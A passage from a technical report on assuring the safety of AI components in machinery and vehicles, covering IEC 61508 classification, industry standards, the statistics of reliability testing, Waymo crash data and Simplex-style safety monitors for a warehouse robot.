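| Camera-based person detector that stops the arm | A1 | II or III | How varied the surroundings are |
| Vision-language planner behind a separate safety stop | C or D | III | Whether the planner can affect the safety function |
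| The same planner without a safety stop | A1 | III | Hardly any |

#### The small verified network

Suppose a network with 30 neurons estimates the robot's stopping distance from its speed, its load and the slope of the floor. The scanner uses the estimate to set how close a person can get to the robot before the scanner cuts the power. The network is at level A1 because a wrong estimate can cause a collision.

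Because the network has only three inputs, a program can prove that the network's estimate is never shorter than the stopping distance given by a physical formula, for any permitted speed, load and slope. One assessor might choose class I because IEC 61508 recognises formal methods and the proof covers every input. TR 5469 partly supports this view, stating that it is possible to demonstrate compliance where a known scientific relationship makes the model transparent and sufficiently complete. Another assessor might choose class II because IEC 61508 has no rules for selecting training data. The manufacturer could avoid the dispute by replacing the network with a table of measured stopping distances and a safety margin.

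#### The person detector

A detector that stops the arm also belongs at level A1. If it monitors one packing table through a fixed camera, under constant light, and all staff wear bright vests, the developer can describe the relevant situations fairly completely, so class II is plausible. If it is mounted on a robot that drives through every aisle and encounters delivery drivers, visitors and people half hidden behind racks, an assessor has more reason to choose class III.

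The classification also depends on how much protection the detector has to provide. TR 5469 notes that additional methods vary in effectiveness between applications and usage levels. An assessor might therefore accept a detector for a function that needs PL b but reject it for one that needs PL e. If the scanner alone provides all the required protection and the detector only slows the robot down earlier, level C fits better. TR 5469 assigns this level to AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable risk.

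#### The planner behind a safety stop

In the warehouse robot as described at the beginning, the vision-language model most likely belongs to class III, since it accepts an open-ended range of orders and nobody can specify its behaviour for all of them. The usage level is harder to determine. TR 5469's example for level C is AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system, as a planner does when it drives the robot towards people.

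Read literally, the scheme then puts the robot in the category for which no sufficient methods are known. This is strange, because TR 5469 explicitly covers safety functions without AI that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The manufacturer could argue for level D, which requires sufficient segregation and behaviour control. The scanner has its own sensors and controller, and the planner cannot change its settings. The motion controller, which uses no AI, could also limit the speed of every movement.

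The scanner's hourly failure limit supports this argument because it stays the same even if the planner drives towards people twice as often. Level D would be hard to defend for a rarely used emergency shut-off, because more frequent demands make its limit stricter.

An assessor could still object that a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the system, keeps the planner away from the scanner's software but does not stop it from creating dangerous situations. This objection is stronger if the planner can switch the scanner to the handover mode from the hazard analysis, in which the arm may move close to people, because the planner then helps decide when the scanner protects them. This rules out level D and brings the planner close to A1. The manufacturer could solve this by making a button on the gripper the only way to switch modes.

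#### The planner without a safety stop

Without the scanner, people depend on the planner to keep the arm away from them. The planner is then a class III technology used at level A1, so no known methods are sufficient. The risk assessment requires a safety function at PL e whether or not the robot has a scanner, so the manufacturer cannot avoid the problem by arguing that the robot has no safety function for the planner to affect.

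The same reasoning applies to hazards that the scanner does not cover. For example, the scanner cannot stop the robot from setting an open drum of solvent beside a heater, so it gives no protection if the planner makes that error. An assessor therefore has to classify the planner separately for each hazardous event.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 will adopt part of this scheme. The draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause does not mention class III, which suggests that the standard does not allow a safety function to rely on class III software.

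According to a note, manufacturers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore correctly advertise that its vision-language planner runs on a SIL 2 computer. That rating would cover failures of the computer, but not the safety of the plans.

The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less restrictive because it includes classes I, II and III in its scope without making class II depend on TS 22440. The two drafts also refer to different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. Since Part 3 is intended for use only with Parts 1 and 2, the narrower rule in Part 1 should probably prevail, but a manufacturer who reads only Part 3 could instead conclude that a class III planner is in scope.

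Neither draft contains a method for assuring a neural network. The provisions on AI in Part 3 only refer to external guidance. An annex on "data driven systems" covers software that engineers configure with data, such as a controller with adjustable limits, rather than neural networks. Most of the detailed requirements for learned components will therefore have to come from TS 22440.

The third edition adds new requirements for software tools, which are relevant when a language model writes code for the scanner's controller. The IEC draft asks developers to classify such a tool in its context of use and to plan, document and assess that use. It defines direct verification as checking a tool's output without relying on another software tool, and indirect verification as checking it with other tools. An engineer who reads the generated code line by line verifies it directly. Running the code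 through a compiler and an automated test program would be indirect verification, and an error in the test program could hide an error in the code.

The final vote on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still listed the new edition as under development in mid-November. The 61508 Association, a British industry body, expects the edition in early 2027, according to its page *Standards Development*. That page is partly out of date, because it lists a draft as due in early 2026 that IEC had already circulated in February 2025.

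The final text may differ from the 2025 drafts. IEC's public summary of Part 1 still describes the clarification on AI in almost the same words as the draft. IEC has dropped AI from the list of significant changes to Part 3, where it came first in the draft. The summaries do not give the conditions for each class, so they do not show whether the two parts now agree.

TS 22440 is also unfinished. A joint working group of the ISO and IEC committee on AI and the functional safety committee responsible for IEC 61508 is writing it in three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. The comment period for the draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry, and that part still had several steps to go before publication. If the third edition appears before the requirements in TS 22440, the rule for class II will refer to a document that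 manufacturers cannot yet apply.

For now, the robot's manufacturer has to work with the 2010 edition and can use TR 5469 as guidance. The draft of the third edition shows how the standard is likely to change, but it has a warning on its cover page against using it for reference.

### Cars, robots, aircraft and medical devices

Many manufacturers follow a standard for their own industry. These standards differ considerably in what they require of a learned component.

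| Field | Main documents | What raises the requirements | Specific demands on a learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 | A higher ASIL | Safety requirements for the AI, control of the data, and a reasoned safety argument |
| Robots | ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 | A higher PL | No separate procedure |
| Aircraft | EASA guidance and planned SAE/EUROCAE standard | More severe effects of a failure, more authority for the AI | Evidence about the data, the training and the performance on new data |
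| Medical devices | IEC 62304 and ISO 14971 | More severe possible injury | No separate procedure in the two standards |

#### Cars

The car industry has the most detailed published route of the four. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a publicly available specification, includes a clause on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems and draws on ISO 21448 for errors that occur without a fault. The ASIL still comes from the vehicle's hazard analysis. Developers then derive requirements for the AI system from the vehicle's safety requirements.

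Suppose the vehicle must brake for pedestrians. The developer might require the detector to find anyone taller than one metre at a distance of up to 50 metres, and never to miss the same person in more than three successive images. The developer then has to show that the data cover the relevant situations, analyse how the detector could fail to meet the requirement, test it, and plan how to monitor its performance on the road. The developer uses this evidence in an assurance argument that the detector meets the requirement.

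This procedure specifies the detector's results, although nobody can specify its inner workings. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves much of the choice of methods and targets to the developer, so two companies can follow it and produce different evidence. ISO allows a publicly available specification like this one to last at most six years, and the planned ISO 8800 series is meant to be more permanent.

#### Robots

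For industrial robots, ISO 10218 requires safety functions and refers to standards such as ISO 13849 for their dependability. It has no separate procedure for learned components. If a manufacturer wants a network to stop the arm, the network has to contribute to the required performance level like any other part of the safety function, but there is no agreed method for showing that it does. ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 report on machine learning and the safety of machinery, excludes safety systems that contain AI. In practice, the lack of a method favours robots like the one in the warehouse, which uses AI for planning and a conventional scanner for protection.

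The planned ISO 25785-1 covers robots that have to balance actively, such as those that walk on two legs. These robots fall over when the scanner cuts the power, so they cannot use the simplest safe state, which is having the power off. The balance controller has to keep working until the robot has sat down or found a stable position. If that controller is a trained network, it becomes part of the safety function, even though a conventional scanner triggers the stop.

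#### Aircraft

Developers of conventional aircraft software must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement. Since this is impossible for the parameters of a neural network, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes "learning assurance" in its guidance. Developers define the operating conditions of the learned component, show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions, control the training process and estimate how well the performance carries over to new data. They then check that the network still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

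EASA's 2024 guidance covers applications in which AI assists people or works with them as a team, and leaves more independent systems for later. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a common development process, ARP6983/ED-324, for models that finish learning before they enter service. The aviation approach would thus require more evidence about training than IEC 61508 does. A vision-language planner would suit this approach poorly, because its developer cannot define representative data for every order it might receive.

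#### Medical devices

IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes by the worst harm a failure could cause: no injury (A), non-serious injury (B), or serious injury or death (C). When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail. If a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans could contribute to a death by overlooking it, it belongs in class C even if it rarely makes mistakes. Higher classes require more complete design documents and more verification, but unlike IEC 61508, IEC 62304 doesn't set a target failure rate.

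The standard also has rules for bought software whose development the manufacturer cannot inspect, which would usually include a foundation model. The manufacturer has to specify what the software must do and, for the higher classes, review the supplier's published list of known faults. This works for a database with numbered bugs. The supplier of a foundation model may describe its general weaknesses, but cannot list every picture the model would misinterpret.

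ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, is easier to apply to AI because it does not assume a particular technology. The manufacturer identifies hazards, reduces the risks, weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit where necessary, and continues to collect information after the device is on the market. That information could reveal, for example, that the brain scan program misses more bleeding on images from a new type of scanner. ISO 14971 does not specify how many misses are acceptable, so the manufacturer has to set a limit and justify it.

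### Can integrity levels include learned components?

Supporters of extending the standards can argue that it seems unfair to exclude neural networks for lacking a measured failure probability, since IEC 61508 does not require one for conventional software. The draft of the third edition states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but IEC still allows a manufacturer to claim that a safety function meets its target failure rate if it fulfils all the requirements. For neural networks, the standards could require suitable methods for collecting data, training and verification, and make them stricter at each higher level. ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's guidance both move towards this approach.

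When software took over safety functions from hardware, engineers kept the integrity levels and added requirements for software development. TR 5469 follows this precedent by keeping the existing concepts of risk reduction and adding measures for AI.

The counterargument is that the claim about ordinary software depends on experience. According to the draft, the requirements against systematic faults come from experience and judgement gained in industry. Engineers have decades of experience with reviews, coding rules and module tests, but much less evidence about how a particular way of selecting pictures or training a network affects the rate of dangerous errors. A list of methods for SIL 3 would be easy to write, but following it might be very weak evidence that a system achieves the failure rate set for that level.

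Developers also expect a neural network, unlike correct software, to make some errors even after they have followed every procedure. Suppose a person detector is the only protection against the robot's arm, and people come within reach ten times an hour. SIL 2 allows the function less than one dangerous failure per million hours, during which there would be ten million encounters. Even if the hardware never failed, the detector could therefore miss at most one person in ten million encounters. A detector that misses one in 10,000 would miss people a thousand times too often.

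This second objection is stronger than the first, but integrity levels can still be useful for some learned components. The levels apply to a whole safety function, and the draft of Part 1 notes that it does not provide a final SIL for part of one. A manufacturer can therefore set separate requirements for the different sources of failure. Failure rates cover the hardware, development methods cover the ordinary software, and a limit on how many people it overlooks covers the network. Together, the three must fit within the risk that the safety function is allowed to leave.

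A proof can show that the small network that estimates stopping distance stays within its limit. The developer of the person detector can at least state the limit, because the task and the operating conditions are reasonably clear. The vision-language planner has neither a complete list of tasks nor a complete definition of a dangerous plan. Before the standards could be extended to it, the manufacturer would have to give it a much narrower job, such as choosing between 20 permitted movements in a fenced area. The manufacturer would then lose much of the flexibility that was the reason for using a foundation model.

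## How much testing would show that an AI system is safe enough?

If a robot's person detector may miss at most one person in ten million encounters, someone has to show that it meets this limit. The most direct way is to run the robot and count its dangerous failures. How long this takes depends mainly on the target failure rate.

### From the target rate to the test time

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently of each other, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then

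P(no failure) = e^(−λt)

The tester wants a test that a robot with too high a failure rate would rarely pass. At the usual 95 percent confidence, "rarely" means at most 5 percent of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

Testing a system against a target of 0.0000001 dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, would take 30 million hours without a failure. One robot running day and night would need about 3,400 years, and 1,000 robots would need about three years and five months.

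If one dangerous failure occurs, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure to that of none and solve e^(−λt)(1 + λt) = 0.05. The required test time then rises by more than half.

| Dangerous failures seen | Test time | Hours for the SIL 3 limit | Years on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / λ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 1 | 4.74 / λ | 47 million | 5,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 / λ | 63 million | 7,200 |
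| 3 | 7.75 / λ | 78 million | 8,800 |

The tester has to choose a row before the test begins. If the tester plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test to 47 million hours, a bad robot gets a second chance to pass. A robot exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The table also assumes that nobody changes the robot after a failure.

Even a robot that is safer than required can easily fail the test. A robot with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22 percent chance of running for 30 million hours without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74 percent. The manufacturer therefore has to make the robot much safer than the target requires to have a fair chance of passing.

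For functions that rarely act, the tester can count demands instead of hours. An emergency shut-off that is allowed to fail once in 100 demands has to work about 300 times in a row, which a technician may be able to test in a few days.

### The limit for aircraft and cars

Aircraft software has some of the strictest reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take 114,155 years on average with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

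They also asked whether testers could save time by correcting faults as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so removing each later one helps less. In the command and control system they examined, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A correction can also introduce a new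 fault that is worse than the old one, and they see no way to rule this out except by running the software for a long time.

Their other result gives a rule of thumb. If all we know about a system is that it has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure.

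In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did similar calculations for automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If their death rate equalled the human rate, estimating it to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

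Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an e-mail to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) regrets that the journal version of the RAND work does not mention Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the argument more than twenty years earlier.

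According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, although Part 7 acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference uses this knowledge to assign a starting probability to every possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the test results. But when failures are so rare that the test may produce none, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody can justify all of them.

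Conservative Bayesian inference needs less information than standard Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) asks engineers for a target failure rate ε, their confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than ε, and the lowest credible rate, which is above zero because even a car with perfect software can have a burst tyre. The method then uses the least favourable set of starting probabilities that fits these statements.

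If a system completes n miles without a failure, the least favourable case puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal, and the rest just above the rate p that the engineers want to claim. For small rates, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the 275 million miles. If engineers are already 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the engineers are only 10 percent confident, they need 476 million miles.

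The formula gives similar results for the robot. Suppose the goal is a failure rate 100 times lower than the SIL 3 limit. If the engineers are 90 percent confident before testing that the robot meets this goal, the required test shrinks from 30 million hours to 7.5 million. At 50 percent confidence, it stays at about 30 million. At 95 percent, the robot needs no test, because the engineers have already assumed what they wanted to show. Most of the saving therefore comes from the prior confidence, so an assessor should examine it at least as closely as the test.

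Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later turned out to be sound. This is plausible for the robot's scanner, but no such record exists for the vision-language planner.

A good record is also hard to build. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the probability that a development method will succeed in its next project. For someone who starts without prior knowledge and has seen the method succeed in n projects out of n, that probability is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ninety percent confidence would therefore require eight comparable projects that all met the target, and someone would have to verify that they did.

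The method can't support a claim stricter than the goal, and failures greatly increase the testing it requires. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers with 90 percent prior confidence want to claim a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death has occurred. They need 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as if they had started by treating all rates as equally likely.

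### Why benchmark accuracy is not a failure rate

A supplier might advertise that its detector finds 99.9 percent of the people in 10,000 benchmark pictures. Butler and Finelli show how to convert such a figure into an hourly failure rate. If a system fails on each input with a constant probability p and receives K inputs per hour, it fails about K × p times an hour. At ten pictures a second, the detector would fail about 36 times an hour. This rate is a poor measure of safety, since missing a person in one picture rarely injures anybody and p is not constant.

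Suppose the arm hits a worker only if the detector misses the worker in ten successive pictures, or for one second. If the misses were independent, this would happen in one in 10³⁰ encounters. If the detector missed the worker in either all ten pictures or none, the extreme case in Pai's airport example, it would happen in one in 1,000. With ten encounters an hour, the arm would then hit somebody about every 100 hours. The benchmark result is compatible with both cases.

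In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for the possibility that test runs depend on each other. Their model includes a separate probability that a run fails when the previous run failed, and engineers state how confident they are that the runs are dependent.

The mix of pictures in the benchmark may also differ from the mix in the warehouse. Suppose the detector misses 5 percent of kneeling people and 0.05 percent of everyone else. If 1 percent of the people in the benchmark are kneeling, the detector misses about 0.1 percent of people overall. In an aisle with low shelves, where 20 percent are kneeling, the same detector misses about 1 percent.

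Even if the detector missed no one in 10,000 independent pictures, the rule of three would show only that it misses fewer than 3 people in 10,000. To show that it misses at most one person in ten million encounters, the tester would need 30 million encounters without a miss. These encounters must also be independent, so a thousand pictures of one worker at one table count as little more than one encounter.

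### Five problems of verification

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists five problems with verifying and validating AI, each of which limits what a test of the robot can show.

- There is no prior specification. A person therefore has to decide whether a grey shape in a test picture is a kneeling worker, and the test is only as good as these decisions.
- Engineers cannot separate one behaviour from the rest, so retraining the detector to recognise forklifts means repeating the tests with kneeling people.
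- Tests cover only a small part of the possible inputs. For the scanner, a tester can concentrate on distances just above and below one metre. A neural network has no such known boundary.
- The behaviour is hard to predict. If a steel beam carries one tonne and three tonnes, it will carry two. If a network recognises a worker in bright and in dim light, it may still fail in between. Littlewood and Strigini describe this lack of continuity as a problem of digital systems in general.
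- The surroundings drift. New lamps, new packaging or a scratched lens can make an old test result unrepresentative, although the network is the same.

Letting the network keep learning might not solve drift. TR 5469 warns that repeated observations can strengthen common cases at the expense of rare ones. A detector that is exposed to thousands of standing workers a day could get worse at recognising one lying on the floor.

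### The evidence from driverless taxis

The largest body of field evidence comes from Alphabet's taxi company Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
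|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The size of the difference depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. It had 7 crashes with injured pedestrians instead of 93. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, with 88 injury crashes instead of 169. These collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. For airbag deployments in head-on collisions, the difference (9 instead of 13) is not statistically significant.

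One can approximate Waymo's 95 percent confidence intervals from the published rates by treating the human rate as exactly known. The rates imply 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. For all injury crashes, the reduction is between about 79 and 85 percent.

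These intervals account only for chance. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. That figure is a national estimate and may not fit each city. But even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate, so the correction can't explain most of the difference.

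Waymo produced both the comparison and the human benchmarks. The crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, the American road safety authority. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations. The method has also passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that paper's main result as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. The figures for 2026 use the same method but come directly from the company.

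An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found that Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, after only 7.1 million miles. That is 85 percent fewer, close to the current 82 percent, although the mileage has since grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to more cities.

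#### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. After one death, it rises to about 435 million. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets.

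Even this fleet has not driven long enough to show that it meets the SIL 3 limit used in functional safety. At 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the failure-free time needed.

#### What independent researchers dispute

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Ladkin on the same mailing list, Koopman (2025) argues against concluding from mileage that automated cars are acceptably safe. Every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Human crash rates vary widely, and companies have an incentive to compare their cars with a favourable one. A low average can also hide risks that people do not accept, such as negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another.

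These objections apply to the whole industry, and Waymo's method addresses some of them better than others. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts all crashes, which leaves less room for choosing a favourable benchmark. But the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and it isn't adjusted for the time of day. Waymo cites an insurance study, still under review, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than cars from recent model years. This suggests that the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference, but the study does not separate out sober drivers.

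Waymo has no comparable answer on updates because it combines the miles driven by all its software versions. Its results are an average over several years of development, and the current version could be better or worse than that average. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few miles for each version, which is true, but the uncertainty remains. It instead uses a safety case to support its claim that a new version is safe enough.

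### Simulation, scenarios and proofs

Testers can simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. When Zhao and colleagues wrote their paper, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on the road and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles are weaker evidence because a simulator contains only what its developers put into it. If they didn't think of steam from a cleaning machine, for example, the simulated robot will never encounter it.

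Scenario tests can support a numerical claim if somebody knows how often each scenario occurs. The rate of dangerous failures from the listed scenarios is

λ = Σ fᵢ · qᵢ

where fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per hour and qᵢ the probability that the robot fails dangerously in it. Suppose steam surrounds the robot once in 1,000 hours. After 30,000 varied trials in steam without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the robot fails in fewer than one case out of 10,000. Steam then contributes less than 0.0000001 failures per hour. In normal operation, the robot would need 30 million hours to encounter steam 30,000 times.

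This does reduce the testing needed, but this one scenario could still use up the whole failure allowance for SIL 3. The sum also omits unlisted scenarios, and simulated trials count only if the simulated steam affects the sensors as real steam does.

Waymo used simulation to study fatal crashes before its cars had driven enough miles to compare their fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes. The study can't reveal crashes that only an automated car would cause, because the sample contains none.

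Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined range. For the small network that estimates the robot's stopping distance, engineers can check the estimate against the physical formula for every combination of speed, load and slope, which no number of tests could do. For the person detector, they can try to prove something narrower, such as that its answer to a particular picture stays the same when the brightness changes by up to 2 percent, but they can't prove that it finds all people.

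Littlewood and Strigini name two weaknesses of proofs that apply to both networks. A proof may contain an error, and it applies to a formal description of the machine rather than the machine itself. If the formula assumes a dry floor and the floor is wet, the robot stops too late even though the proof is correct. A proof can still raise the prior confidence in a conservative Bayesian calculation and so shorten the road test or field trial.

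### What an update does to the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. If the manufacturer updates the robots' software every week, almost 180,000 robots would have to run day and night to collect 30 million hours on one version.

Discarding all earlier evidence seems excessive if the update only changes the robot's voice. Zhao and colleagues therefore let engineers state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers.

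| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is much larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed in total because the engineers began with 90 percent confidence in the old version's safety, but know about the new one only by comparison. With 80 percent confidence, the method has to allow for the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not safe enough. A very long clean record makes this possibility more likely, because an almost perfect old version would be expected to have one. Past a certain point, more miles with the old version therefore increase the number needed with the new one.

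Justifying the 99 percent is the hard part. An engineer who has corrected one line of ordinary code may be able to justify it, but retraining a network can change its answer to any input. When a supplier replaces a foundation model without giving details, the robot's manufacturer has hardly any basis for such a figure.

More recent work describes compromises. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives earlier evidence less weight when an automated vehicle moves to a different area, instead of counting it fully or discarding it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on staged deployment, in which a period of safe operation justifies the next, larger stage. The warehouse could put a new model into ten robots first and the other 990 later. This limits the damage from a bad update, but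 ten robots together run for only about 7,000 hours in a month, so they would reveal only fairly frequent failures.

If the robot's safety depends mainly on the scanner, more of the evidence still applies after an update to the planner, because the scanner stays the same. Zhao and colleagues use a similar argument to justify treating a car's overall failure rate as constant while its learned components change. They call this a first approximation, because new software also changes the dangerous situations the safety subsystem has to handle. If the old planner had the robot carry crates low and the new one has it carry them at head height, the scanner's good record at ankle height is weak evidence about the new risk.

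## How can a system be kept safe when its AI component may err?

Testing can't show that the robot's vision-language model makes few enough dangerous mistakes, and every update to the model weakens the test evidence. Designers can instead build the system so that the model's mistakes don't lead to harm. Usually, a complex component performs the task while a simpler, independent safety monitor checks it and can bring the equipment to a safe state. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, says an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on better AI.

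With this design, the manufacturer has to prove that the monitor detects danger in time, even in situations that mislead the planner, rather than that the planner is almost always right.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation. It has three parts:

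- A high-performance controller does the work but comes with no guarantee of safety.
- A simple back-up controller keeps the system safe, possibly with worse performance.
- A decision module switches to the back-up controller when the first controller's commands could become dangerous.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the decision module and the back-up controller in advance. The decision module can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that these measures only limit the learned controller's authority and do not verify the controller itself.

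The decision module has to switch while the back-up controller can still prevent the accident, so a module that only checks whether the robot is touching something would always be too late. Suppose the robot's base drives towards a rack at 1.5 metres per second. The brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. The base travels 0.3 metres before braking begins and 0.75 metres while braking, so the module has to switch at least 1.05 metres from the rack. If a heavy load halves the deceleration, it has to switch at least 1.8 metres away.

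A back-up controller that engineers can verify in advance may be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation. In the warehouse robot, ordinary software could check each new movement and accept it only if it had already found a safe way to stop afterwards. Otherwise, the robot would carry out the last stopping plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their architecture is safe and apply it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where neural networks steer to avoid collisions but occasionally give unsafe commands. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft or robot moves.

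*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies the same division of authority to robots with a vision-language planner. Only a separate gate can approve a command, and it uses reachability analysis to check where the command could take a robot. The trials included a person moving through the workspace, but they also used speed limits, supervision and an emergency stop. The paper warns against treating the trials as a safety certification.

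### Limits on distance, force and workspace

Around robots, the most common monitor compares the distance to a person with the distance needed to stop. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The required distance is

S = v_p · (t_r + t_b) + v_r · t_r + b + m

where v_p is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time of the monitor and brakes, t_b the braking time, b the braking distance and m a margin for measurement errors. The table assumes a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the same brakes as before and a margin of 0.2 metres.

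| Robot speed | Reaction time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 3.2 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 1.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 s | 8.8 m |

The robot can therefore keep working near people if it slows down as they approach. Stopping when a person is one metre away is enough only if the robot has already slowed to about 0.35 metres per second. The last row shows why a large model that takes two seconds to answer is a poor distance monitor in an aisle.

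In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a language model directs a humanoid robot under rules based on the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. If a person is closer than one metre, for example, the robot may move at no more than 30 percent of its top speed. It also has to stop if the camera disconnects, because the camera is not safety-rated. This rule does not cover a camera that is dazzled by the sun but still sends pictures. The rules are also part of the model's instructions, which the model may fail to follow. To serve as a safety function, they would have to run in a separate controller, like the robot's scanner.

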